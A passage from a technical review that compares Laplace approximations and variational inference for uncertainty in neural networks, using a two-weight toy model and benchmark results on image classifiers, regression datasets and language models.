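Averaging over a region can also change where training ends. Suppose the loss for a single weight has a narrow valley with a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and a separate wide valley with a minimum loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. Ordinary training that finds the lowest point ends in the narrow valley, but the wide one is ten times wider and contains about 86% of the posterior probability. The variational objective is the minimum loss plus half the logarithm of the curvature, up to a constant. It is 2.3 for the narrow valley and 0.5 for the wide one, so variational training favors the wide valley. Laplace, applied after ordinary training, would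 put accurate error bars around the narrow valley and miss most of the posterior.

Shen and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat regions partly explains their results. Their experiments let us separate the effect of training from that of averaging predictions. The table shows the NLL for two networks, with SGD as the ordinary training method.

| Prediction | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
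|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.917 | 1.083 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 0.884 | 1.284 |
| IVON, average over 64 draws | 0.869 | 0.912 |

On ImageNet, the mean weights alone give about two thirds of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights do worse than SGD, and all of the improvement comes from averaging. Variational training can therefore find better weights, but doesn't always.

### What a factorised Gaussian gets wrong

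Even the best mean-field Gaussian leaves out the correlations between weights. The table shows the effect on the two-weight network:

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope | Variance of $v-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, by numerical integration | 1.95 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Linearised Laplace, full covariance | 2.00 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Best mean-field Gaussian | 1.91 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

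The mean-field error bar on the slope is a third too wide, while the mean-field variance of $v-w$ is a fifth of what it should be. Laplace makes the variance of $v-w$ about twice as large as it should be. In the real network, unequal weights must be larger to keep the same slope, and the prior penalises larger weights, but the linear model leaves out this effect.

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that mean-field variational inference can overestimate uncertainty in linear regression, even though variational inference has a reputation for underestimating it. If all weights have the same prior variance, the average predictive variance at the training inputs is never below the exact value and is usually above it. For test inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, mean-field variances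 are too small on average.

The two errors are linked because the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance always averages 1 across the principal directions of the exact posterior. In the linear model of the two-weight network, the ratio is 1.91 for the direction that changes the slope and 0.09 for the direction that does not.

This can get worse as more weights share the same information. Suppose the data determine only the sum of $P$ weights and reduce the variance in that direction to 1/21 of its prior value. The mean-field variance is $1/(1+20/P)$ of the prior value, which is about 9% for two weights and 98% for 1,000. With 1,000 weights, the model would report almost as much uncertainty as before training, even though it had learned the sum. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field reduction in variance can disappear entirely as the number of weights grows.

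This explains why a cold posterior can help mean-field methods even when the prior and likelihood are correct. In the linear model, a temperature of 0.52 would give the slope the exact variance, but it would also reduce the variance of $v-w$ from 0.18 to 0.10, further from the exact value of 2. Correcting the variance of $v-w$ would take a temperature of 11. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues found that cooling helps on familiar inputs and warming helps on unfamiliar ones. A temperature tuned on familiar validation data can therefore make warnings about unfamiliar inputs less reliable.

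These proofs cover only linear regression, but they also apply to diagonal Laplace, because it gives the same Gaussian as mean-field inference in that setting.

### How cooling affects each method

The temperature study by Cheng and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows how much cooling helps each method. The researchers trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with three random seeds per setting, and plotted the scores against temperature but did not list them in tables.

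Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, benefited from cooling but had the weakest results overall even at their best temperatures. Linearised Laplace was only slightly better in accuracy and Brier score. The strongest methods trained several networks together and pushed them to differ. These methods often matched or beat ordinary training, and most were less sensitive to temperature.

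The paper calls Laplace's response to cooling "pronounced" in one place and "mixed" in another. Laplace had a good NLL but a much worse ECE. Error bars that are too wide could produce this pattern. For example, a classifier that is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 85% has an ECE of about 0.10, but it avoids the confident mistakes that NLL penalises most.

The study used a diagonal GGN for Laplace, so its results don't apply to Laplace with a full or KFAC covariance. Any benefit from cooling may arise because diagonal Laplace, like mean-field inference, ignores correlations between weights.

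Within each method, the curves for the four priors were nearly identical, so the choice of method mattered far more than the family of the prior. The width of the prior could still matter, because Cheng and colleagues kept the priors' settings fixed. Lowering the temperature shrinks a Laplace covariance, so cooling may have partly made up for a prior that was too wide. Cheng and colleagues also chose training settings by validation accuracy, which could disadvantage a method on NLL or ECE. They attribute spikes in the Laplace curves to this choice.

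### Benchmarks on image classifiers

Shen and colleagues judged IVON much more favourably. They compared it with last-layer linearised Laplace on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how well each method separates CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers and flowers, respectively.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC, house numbers | OOD AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
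| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | – | – |

IVON and Bayes by Backprop both fit a mean-field Gaussian, but only IVON beats Laplace on every score. Much of the difference between the two must therefore come from how well they are optimised. An earlier version of IVON also won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a near-exact posterior. The winning entry combined several runs, so the result doesn't show that a single mean-field Gaussian is accurate.

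The conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results may come from their experimental set-up. Shen and colleagues warn that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, which a standard ResNet-18 contains. Cheng and colleagues also left out data augmentation and searched only a few training settings. IVON's good results evidently depend on the architecture and on tuning.

Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared Laplace and IVON on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. They fine-tuned the attention layers in the last two blocks of a pretrained model and used a diagonal covariance for both methods. Their new prediction method passes a Gaussian through the network layer by layer, so it needs only one forward pass. It also multiplies the variance by a factor tuned on validation data. The table gives the ECE.

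| Dataset | Laplace, linearised | IVON, 50 draws | Laplace, new predictor | IVON, new predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| RESISC (aerial images) | 0.053 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.043 |

With the new predictor, the two methods have almost the same ECE on four of the five datasets. With their usual predictors they differ more, and neither is always better. Tuning the variance scale on the same kind of data probably removes much of the difference, as temperature scaling would.

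Laplace and IVON with the new predictor also showed a large difference on RESISC despite equal ECE. Laplace had an NLL of 0.353 and an accuracy of 89.2%, compared with 0.619 and 86.7% for IVON.

On smaller networks, the same researchers gave Laplace a richer covariance than IVON. Linearised Laplace with a full covariance had a lower NLL than IVON on nine of 11 regression datasets. With KFAC, it also had a lower NLL on all four small image datasets. On one of these, a set of medical scans, IVON had an average confidence of about 85% but an accuracy of 47%, which gave an NLL of 6.1 compared with 2.0 for Laplace. Covariance can't explain all of that gap, because IVON also learned worse weights, as its accuracy was below the 63% that Laplace reached.

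### Benchmarks with ensembles and sampling

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) compared Laplace and mean-field inference with a ten-member ensemble and Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling that combined several chains. The regression networks had about 700 weights, and Laplace covered only the last layer. The table shows results for two of the four regression datasets, with errors measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), and for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 76,106 weights.

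| Test | Laplace | Mean-field | Ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, RMSE | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Energy, NLL | 1.046 | 0.945 | −1.561 | −1.947 |
| Concrete, RMSE | 0.482 | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| Concrete, NLL | 1.131 | 0.998 | 0.510 | −0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 78.5% | 71.3% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.673 | 0.841 | 0.534 | 0.515 |

Mean-field inference has a lower NLL than Laplace in all three tests and on the other two regression datasets. But the regression NLLs are weak evidence about either method's epistemic uncertainty, because both models probably assumed a noise variance near 1. With an RMSE of 0.065, a Gaussian error bar of the right size would give an NLL of about −1.3. Laplace's NLL of 1.046 implies a standard deviation of about 1.1, 17 times the typical error, and the mean-field error bars are also far too wide.

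Laplace had a lower RMSE than mean-field inference on three of the four datasets and higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that mean-field training often reached worse weights. Laplace's high NLL on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include the plain network.

Most of these comparisons omit temperature scaling. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) included it in tests on four image datasets, with five random seeds. Temperature scaling and ensembles improved the NLL substantially and were consistently well calibrated, while Laplace and standard variational training sometimes made the NLL worse than the plain network's. On heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling again did consistently well, and Laplace with a prior tuned by the marginal likelihood was somewhat competitive on NLL.

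Wenger and colleagues' own variational method also did well. It starts the Gaussian at the prior and minimises only the expected loss, without the KL divergence. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, gradient descent removes the variance in directions that affect the training outputs and leaves the rest at its prior value. In the linear model of the two-weight network, the variance of $v-w$ would stay at 2 and the variance of the slope would fall to zero. The method can keep correlations because its covariance isn't diagonal, but zero variance at the training points is hard to justify when the labels are noisy.

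Gains for a single network may also disappear in an ensemble. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) refined last-layer Laplace with a variational method that allows a non-Gaussian posterior. Among five methods for single networks, the refined version had an average rank of 2.4 on predictive density (1 is best), compared with 3.1 for Laplace and 4.6 for the plain network. With 20 networks, plain ensembles ranked 2.2, ahead of ensembles with Laplace (3.4) or the refined version (3.6). The researchers report a similar pattern for IVON. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found that an ensemble of five IVON networks had a lower NLL (0.179) than an ordinary ensemble of five (0.198).

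### Language models

Studies of language models have tested the two approaches separately. Shen and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. IVON lowered the validation perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) of a model with 773 million weights from 13.0 to 12.6. This shows that variational training works at that scale, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is small by current standards.

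They also fine-tuned all the weights of DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million parameters, on eight tasks. The average score was 91.1 with IVON's mean weights and 90.7 with AdamW, a variant of Adam. However, DeBERTaV3's creators had reported an average of 91.4 with AdamW, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. These scores measure task performance, not the quality of uncertainty estimates.

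Li, Klasson and colleagues applied Laplace to some layers of a fine-tuned GPT-2. On a set of yes-or-no questions, linearised predictions had an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0.086, compared with 38% and 0.259 when the original network was run with sampled weights. Sampled Laplace can underfit badly on language models too.

The theory of the two-weight network gives some idea of what to expect from low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), because in the smallest case the matrix product that LoRA learns is a product of two numbers, like the slope $vw$. A mean-field Gaussian drops the correlation between the two numbers, which would make predictions on familiar text too uncertain. KFAC Laplace, which Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used for LoRA, also drops correlations between the two matrices, so it could make a similar error. Variational LoRA could still do better if training finds better weights.

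A fair test would fine-tune the same model both ways, tune the prior or temperature on the same validation data, and include temperature scaling, which was competitive in tests by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues. Users should also check the number of examples set in the variational method. IVON normally uses $N$ in the formula for $\sigma^2$, but Shen and colleagues use other values when fine-tuning on small datasets. With the same weight decay and curvature, using $10N$ makes every variance ten times smaller, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.1.

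### The case for each approach

The main argument for Laplace is that a developer can add it to a trained network without changing the linearised mean, and can adjust the prior variance or the covariance later without retraining. Laplace can also keep correlations that a mean-field Gaussian drops.

Laplace is also faster at prediction time. Li, Klasson and colleagues measured 3.7 milliseconds per image for a plain vision transformer, 17 for linearised Laplace and 208 for IVON with 50 draws. Their single-pass predictor took 4 to 15 milliseconds, depending on how many correlations it kept, so IVON's predictions need not be slow if the predictor's approximations are acceptable.

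The argument for variational training is that uncertainty can improve the network itself. IVON raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 77.5%, whereas linearised Laplace is not designed to improve accuracy. Training also produces a curvature estimate with no extra computation, and Shen and colleagues used it to find unusual or possibly mislabelled training images. But the developer has to control training, and variational training can also make the network worse. The mean-field classifiers, for example, lost accuracy on medical scans and CIFAR-10.

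## Improving Laplace without variational inference

A variational method is worth the extra effort only if it outperforms both standard Laplace and the other ways of improving it. The main alternatives address four faults in standard Laplace. Its curvature matrix omits second-order terms, its Gaussian has the wrong shape, its prior on the weights is arbitrary, and it produces a distribution over predictions only indirectly, through a distribution over weights.

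### Restoring missing curvature

The GGN drops the part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals. *Improving the Linearized Laplace Approximation via Quadratic Approximations* (Jiménez, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) restores some of it with a method called QLA. For each training point, QLA starts from the Jacobian and multiplies it ten times by that point's exact Hessian, which turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature. The refined vector then replaces the Jacobian in the curvature matrix. Predictions still use the linear model, so their means don't change.

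We can compare the results on the two-weight example:

| Curvature | Variance of the output | Variance of $v-w$ |
|---|---|---|
| GGN | $0.190x^2$ | 2 |
| QLA | $0.200x^2$ | 2 |
| Full Hessian | $0.200x^2$ | 1 |

QLA matches the full Hessian for the output but not for $v-w$, because it keeps only one direction per training point. The GGN's larger error is in the variance of $v-w$, which is 0.91 under the exact posterior.

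QLA can also get the sign of the curvature wrong. If training stops at $v=w=0.5$, the data term has a curvature of −7.25 in the direction that raises both weights, and QLA counts it as +7.25. This keeps the covariance valid, but the error bar is then too narrow for the wrong reason. (These figures assume that QLA gives each refined vector the size of the curvature. The published formulas scale it to length 1 and don't show how to restore its size.)

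Jiménez and colleagues tested QLA on five small regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of the data along each input in turn. NLL fell from 2.870 to 2.839 on the energy dataset and by about 0.001 or less on the other four. CRPS improved slightly on four datasets and worsened slightly on the yacht dataset. All the differences are much smaller than the reported spread across splits. Both methods used the same networks, so a paired test might still show that the gains are real, but most are too small to matter. The gains are probably small partly because a well-fitted network has residuals of both signs, whose contributions largely cancel.

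### Equivalent weights

Sampled Laplace underfits because a Gaussian cannot follow the curve of weight settings that give the same output. In the two-weight network, we can multiply $v$ by any positive number and divide $w$ by the same number without changing the output for any input.

Linearised Laplace avoids the underfitting, but its error bars still depend on which of the equivalent weight settings training reached. For example, $v=20$ and $w=0.1$ give the same slope of 2 as $v=w=\sqrt2$. With a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the output's variance before seeing any data is $400x^2$ for the first setting and $4x^2$ for the second. The data determine the slope well, which reduces these variances to $0.200x^2$ and $0.190x^2$. An output that the data did not constrain would keep the hundredfold difference. Weight decay pushes training towards the balanced setting, so the problem mostly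 affects networks trained with little or no weight decay.

Some weight changes preserve a network's outputs at the training inputs but change them elsewhere. If a network $ax+b$ is trained on one point at $x=1$, raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 keeps the output at $x=1$ the same but raises the output at $x=10$ by 9. A good approximation should allow such changes because they show which predictions the data don't determine.

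### Following the curve with a random walk

In 2024, Roy, Miani and colleagues proposed Laplace diffusion, which bends the distribution along the curve. We can build a sample from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian by adding many small random steps with the same covariance. Laplace diffusion recomputes the curvature before each step, so the steps follow the curve. It then predicts with the original, non-linear network.

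Even small steps along a tangent leave the curve slightly, and in the two-weight network they always reduce the slope. Shorter steps don't help, because more of them are needed and the errors add up to the same total. The exact theory of random walks on curved surfaces includes a correction that requires derivatives of the curvature matrix, but the practical version omits the correction.

| Method | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope |
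|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.95 | 0.45 |
| Sampled Laplace with the GGN | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Laplace diffusion without the correction | about 1.6 | about 0.4 |
| Laplace diffusion with the correction | 1.98 | 0.44 |

In this example, the practical version corrects the spread but only a little of the shortfall in the slope. It did much better on image classifiers. In the next table, the unfamiliar images are clothing for the MNIST classifier, digits for the Fashion-MNIST classifier and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

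| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 14.6% | 1.176 | 0.50 |
| MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 0.117 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 0.022 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled Laplace | 9.8% | 1.295 | 0.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linearised Laplace | 86.2% | 0.207 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Laplace diffusion | 90.6% | 0.141 | 0.76 |
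| CIFAR-10 | Sampled Laplace | 71.7% | 0.422 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised Laplace | 86.3% | 0.222 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace diffusion | 90.5% | 0.155 | 0.86 |

On MNIST, sampled Laplace had an average confidence of 58.9% but an accuracy of 14.6%. The researchers also report ECE, but some values are impossible under the usual definition. Laplace diffusion had an average confidence of 98.8% and an accuracy of 98.7% on MNIST, so its ECE cannot exceed 0.025, yet the reported value is 0.137.

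The results show that following the curve can fix the underfitting of sampled Laplace. They are weaker evidence that diffusion beats linearised Laplace, because linearised predictions normally stay close to the trained network's accuracy, and 92.6% is low for MNIST. The linearised error bars were probably too wide. If so, a better prior variance would close part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't include the trained network without Laplace.

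### Keeping only the directions that the data leave free

Miani, Roy and Hauberg proposed a simpler distribution, the projected posterior. It keeps the full prior variance in every direction that leaves all training outputs unchanged and has zero variance in all others. This is the exact posterior for the linear model if the data have no noise, the network fits them perfectly and the prior is centred on the trained weights.

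In the two-weight example, $v-w$ keeps its variance of 2 but the slope has zero variance, so the error bar is zero at every positive input, even at $x=10$. The method makes more sense for networks with far more weights than training outputs, where predictions on unfamiliar inputs can depend on many free directions.

To draw a sample, the algorithm starts with a random change in the weights and removes the part that would alter the outputs for the first batch of training data. It repeats this for each remaining batch, then cycles through the batches again until the result settles. For large networks, each round takes about as long as one pass of ordinary training, and more rounds are needed when batches are similar. If two batches each rule out one direction of weight change, a round removes 75% of the remaining error when the directions are 60 degrees apart, but only 3% when they are 10 degrees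 apart.

On familiar test images, the projected posterior left the trained network's NLL unchanged, at 0.080 on MNIST and 0.422 on CIFAR-10. A variant for networks with many outputs preserves each training example's loss instead of its outputs. This leaves far more directions free, and its NLL was higher, at 1.225 on MNIST and 2.643 on CIFAR-10.

Miani, Beretta and Hauberg developed a faster way to calculate the same variance, which they used to detect unfamiliar inputs. It finds the main curvature directions and compresses each one into a vector with far fewer entries, in a way that nearly preserves lengths. The uncertainty score is the squared length of the Jacobian minus the part that lies in those directions. In their comparison, each method could store only three vectors with as many entries as the network has weights.

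The results varied widely. For a small convolutional network trained on clothing images, the AUROC against digits was 0.94, compared with 0.80 for low-rank linearised Laplace and 0.92 for an ensemble. For a fully connected network trained on digits, the AUROC against clothing was 0.26, while diagonal Laplace and the ensemble both reached 0.94. The 0.26 means that a clothing image usually got less uncertainty than a digit, which could happen if the clothing images had smaller Jacobians. The method also ran on an ImageNet classifier with 200 million weights, where its AUROC for eight left-out classes ranged from 0.37 to 0.83.

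### A tube around the trained weights

Riemannian Laplace methods measure distance in weight space by how much the loss or the predictions change, and bend their draws accordingly. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that the more faithful versions are hard to scale because they need repeated curvature fits, curved shortest paths or long sampling runs. David's alternative follows a single path through the weights and adds random variation around it:

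1. Find the 30 directions of highest curvature at the trained weights.
2. Take a small step in a random direction at right angles to those 30, and use the gradient of the loss to steer back towards low loss.
3. Repeat until there are 40 stored points, adjusting the 30 directions so that they stay at right angles to the path.
4. For each draw, pick a stored point at random and add Gaussian noise in the 30 directions, with a scale tuned on validation data.
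5. Recompute the statistics of any batch normalisation layers, run the original network, and average the predictions of 25 draws.

The distribution inside the tube is very different from the Laplace posterior. Laplace gives the least variance to high-curvature directions, while the tube has Gaussian noise only in those directions and multiplies its standard deviation by 4. David describes the result as a tempered Gaussian whose scale does not match the full-data covariance.

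The table shows the averages for five networks trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The low-rank method is Faller and Martin's, with its scale tuned on validation data.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 | 0.870 |
| Last-layer linearised Laplace | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
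| Low-rank linearised Laplace | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.041 | 0.843 |
| Tubular method | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 | 0.867 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 | 0.862 |

The tubular method has the lowest ECE, and it beat temperature scaling on all five networks. Its lead in NLL is only 0.009, though, and last-layer Laplace detects house numbers better. Last-layer Laplace has a poor NLL because its prior was tuned by marginal likelihood. When David tuned it on validation data instead, the best prior was so narrow that the predictions were almost the same as the trained network's.

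The curved path contributes almost nothing to this result. In a separate test on three of the networks, sampling only around the trained weights gave an NLL of 0.958 and an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.956 and 0.016 for the full path. Recomputing the high-curvature directions along the path took an extra 89 minutes per network and barely changed the scores. Random directions gave a slightly lower NLL than high-curvature ones but a higher ECE.

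The path had a larger effect after fine-tuning a CIFAR-100 network on a small amount of CIFAR-10 data. Sampling from the whole path raised the average variance of the predictions from about 0.0009 to 0.0023, but the NLL stayed at 0.647.

Temperature scaling also did better than the tubular method on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and on ImageNet. On the corrupted images, its NLL was 2.390, compared with 2.464 for the tubular method, and both had an ECE of 0.118. On ImageNet, its NLL and ECE were both lower. The tubular method's main success is therefore better calibration on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, and a straight Gaussian with a tuned scale achieves nearly all of that improvement.

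### Putting the prior on functions

The usual prior gives every weight the same variance, but few users know which variance would produce plausible predictions. FSP-Laplace, which Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues introduced in 2024, places the prior on the network's outputs instead. The user chooses a Gaussian process, such as one that favours smooth or periodic functions, and training penalises functions that are unlikely under it. The method then linearises the trained network to obtain a Laplace approximation in which this penalty replaces the usual prior precision.

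Suppose the user of the two-weight network expects the output at $x=10$ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If we apply the prior at that input only, the slope has a prior variance of 1. Combining this with the data's precision of 5 gives

$$\text{slope}=\frac{5\times2.2}{1+5}\approx1.83,\qquad \text{output variance}=\frac{x^2}{1+5}\approx0.167x^2.$$

The answer no longer depends on how the slope divides between $v$ and $w$, because weight settings that produce the same function get the same penalty. But the variance at $x=-1$ is still zero, because a prior on functions cannot add uncertainty that the linearised network cannot express. With FMGP, the variance there is not zero.

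Cinquin and colleagues report that FSP-Laplace gives better results on problems where users have useful prior knowledge, as in many scientific applications, and competitive results on standard tasks. Because the prior affects training, users can't simply add FSP-Laplace to a downloaded network.

### Approximating the prediction directly

*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* skips the distribution over weights. Its method, SSLA, adds a possible answer $y$ for a new input to the training data, refits the model and measures how much the fit suffers. The log probability density of $y$ is approximately

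$$\Delta\log(\text{likelihood})+\Delta\log(\text{prior})-\tfrac12\,\Delta\log\det(\text{curvature}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change caused by adding the new point.

In the linear model of the two-weight example, the prediction at $x=10$ is 20. Adding the point (10, 25) moves the slope from 2 to 2.475, so the model can fit the new point and still fit the other data nearly as well. The log density at 25 is only 0.62 lower than at 20, which is exactly the difference under a Gaussian that includes the full epistemic variance.

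Refitting for every test input takes too long for large models, so a faster version, ASSLA, keeps the original weights. But refitting is the most useful part of the calculation. Without it, the log density at $y = 25$ is 12.5 lower than at $y = 20$, as if noise were the only uncertainty. ASSLA still gives the right density at $y = 20$, but with fixed noise and a GGN, its curvature term is the same for every $y$, so it cannot widen the error bar.

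The paper includes a direct comparison with variational inference on one simulated regression problem whose noise varies with the input. The table shows the percentage of test points that fell inside the stated intervals.

| Method | 95% interval | 75% interval | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLA, full covariance | 92% | 76% | 56% |
| ASSLA | 76% | 60% | 56% |
| Laplace | 100% | 92% | 68% |
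| Mean-field variational inference | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| More flexible variational inference | 92% | 80% | 64% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 88% | 76% | 68% |

The paper concludes that the flexible variational method's coverage is closest to the stated levels, but the coverage of SSLA with a full covariance is at least as close at all three levels. With KFAC instead, SSLA's 50% interval covered 72% of the test points. The reported percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests that there were only 25 test points. That would be too few to rank the leading methods.

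ASSLA had a lower NLL than Laplace on seven of eight real datasets. On the eighth, a dataset of liver disorders, its 95% intervals covered only 49% of the test points and its NLL was 5.94, compared with 1.68 for Laplace. On the other seven, Laplace's NLL was between 0.92 and 1.06. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 has an NLL of 0.92 even when its prediction is exactly right, so the noise standard deviation in Laplace was probably about as large as that of the standardised targets. ASSLA's gains may come mostly from a smaller noise variance.

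### Costs and missing comparisons

The table lists what each repair requires beyond ordinary training, and whether its main experiments included a variational method.

| Method | Preparation | Prediction | Variational method tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLA | Ten Hessian-vector products per training point | Same as linearised Laplace | No |
| Laplace diffusion | Repeated curvature calculations for each draw | One run of the network per draw | No |
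| Projected posterior | Several passes through the training data for each draw | One linearised prediction per draw | No |
| Tubular method | One curvature search and 39 short steps | 25 runs of the network, plus new normalisation statistics for each draw | Not VaLLA, FMGP or IVON |
| SSLA | One curvature matrix | Refitting for every test input | Yes, on one simulated problem |
| ASSLA | One curvature matrix | One determinant per test input | Yes, on the same problem |

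VaLLA's best-supported gain is a lower NLL for regression networks that assume constant noise, and none of the non-variational methods in this section directly competes with it there. QLA also applies to regression, but its gains are tiny, and nobody has run it on the three large datasets used to test VaLLA.

For classification, the closest indirect comparison is between the tubular method and IVON, because both studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The tubular method lowered the NLL from 1.040 to 0.951, and IVON lowered it from 1.083 to 0.912. IVON's reduction is almost twice as large, but the two studies used different training set-ups. Temperature scaling alone accounts for 0.080 of the tubular method's 0.089 reduction, and the IVON result has no temperature-scaling baseline.
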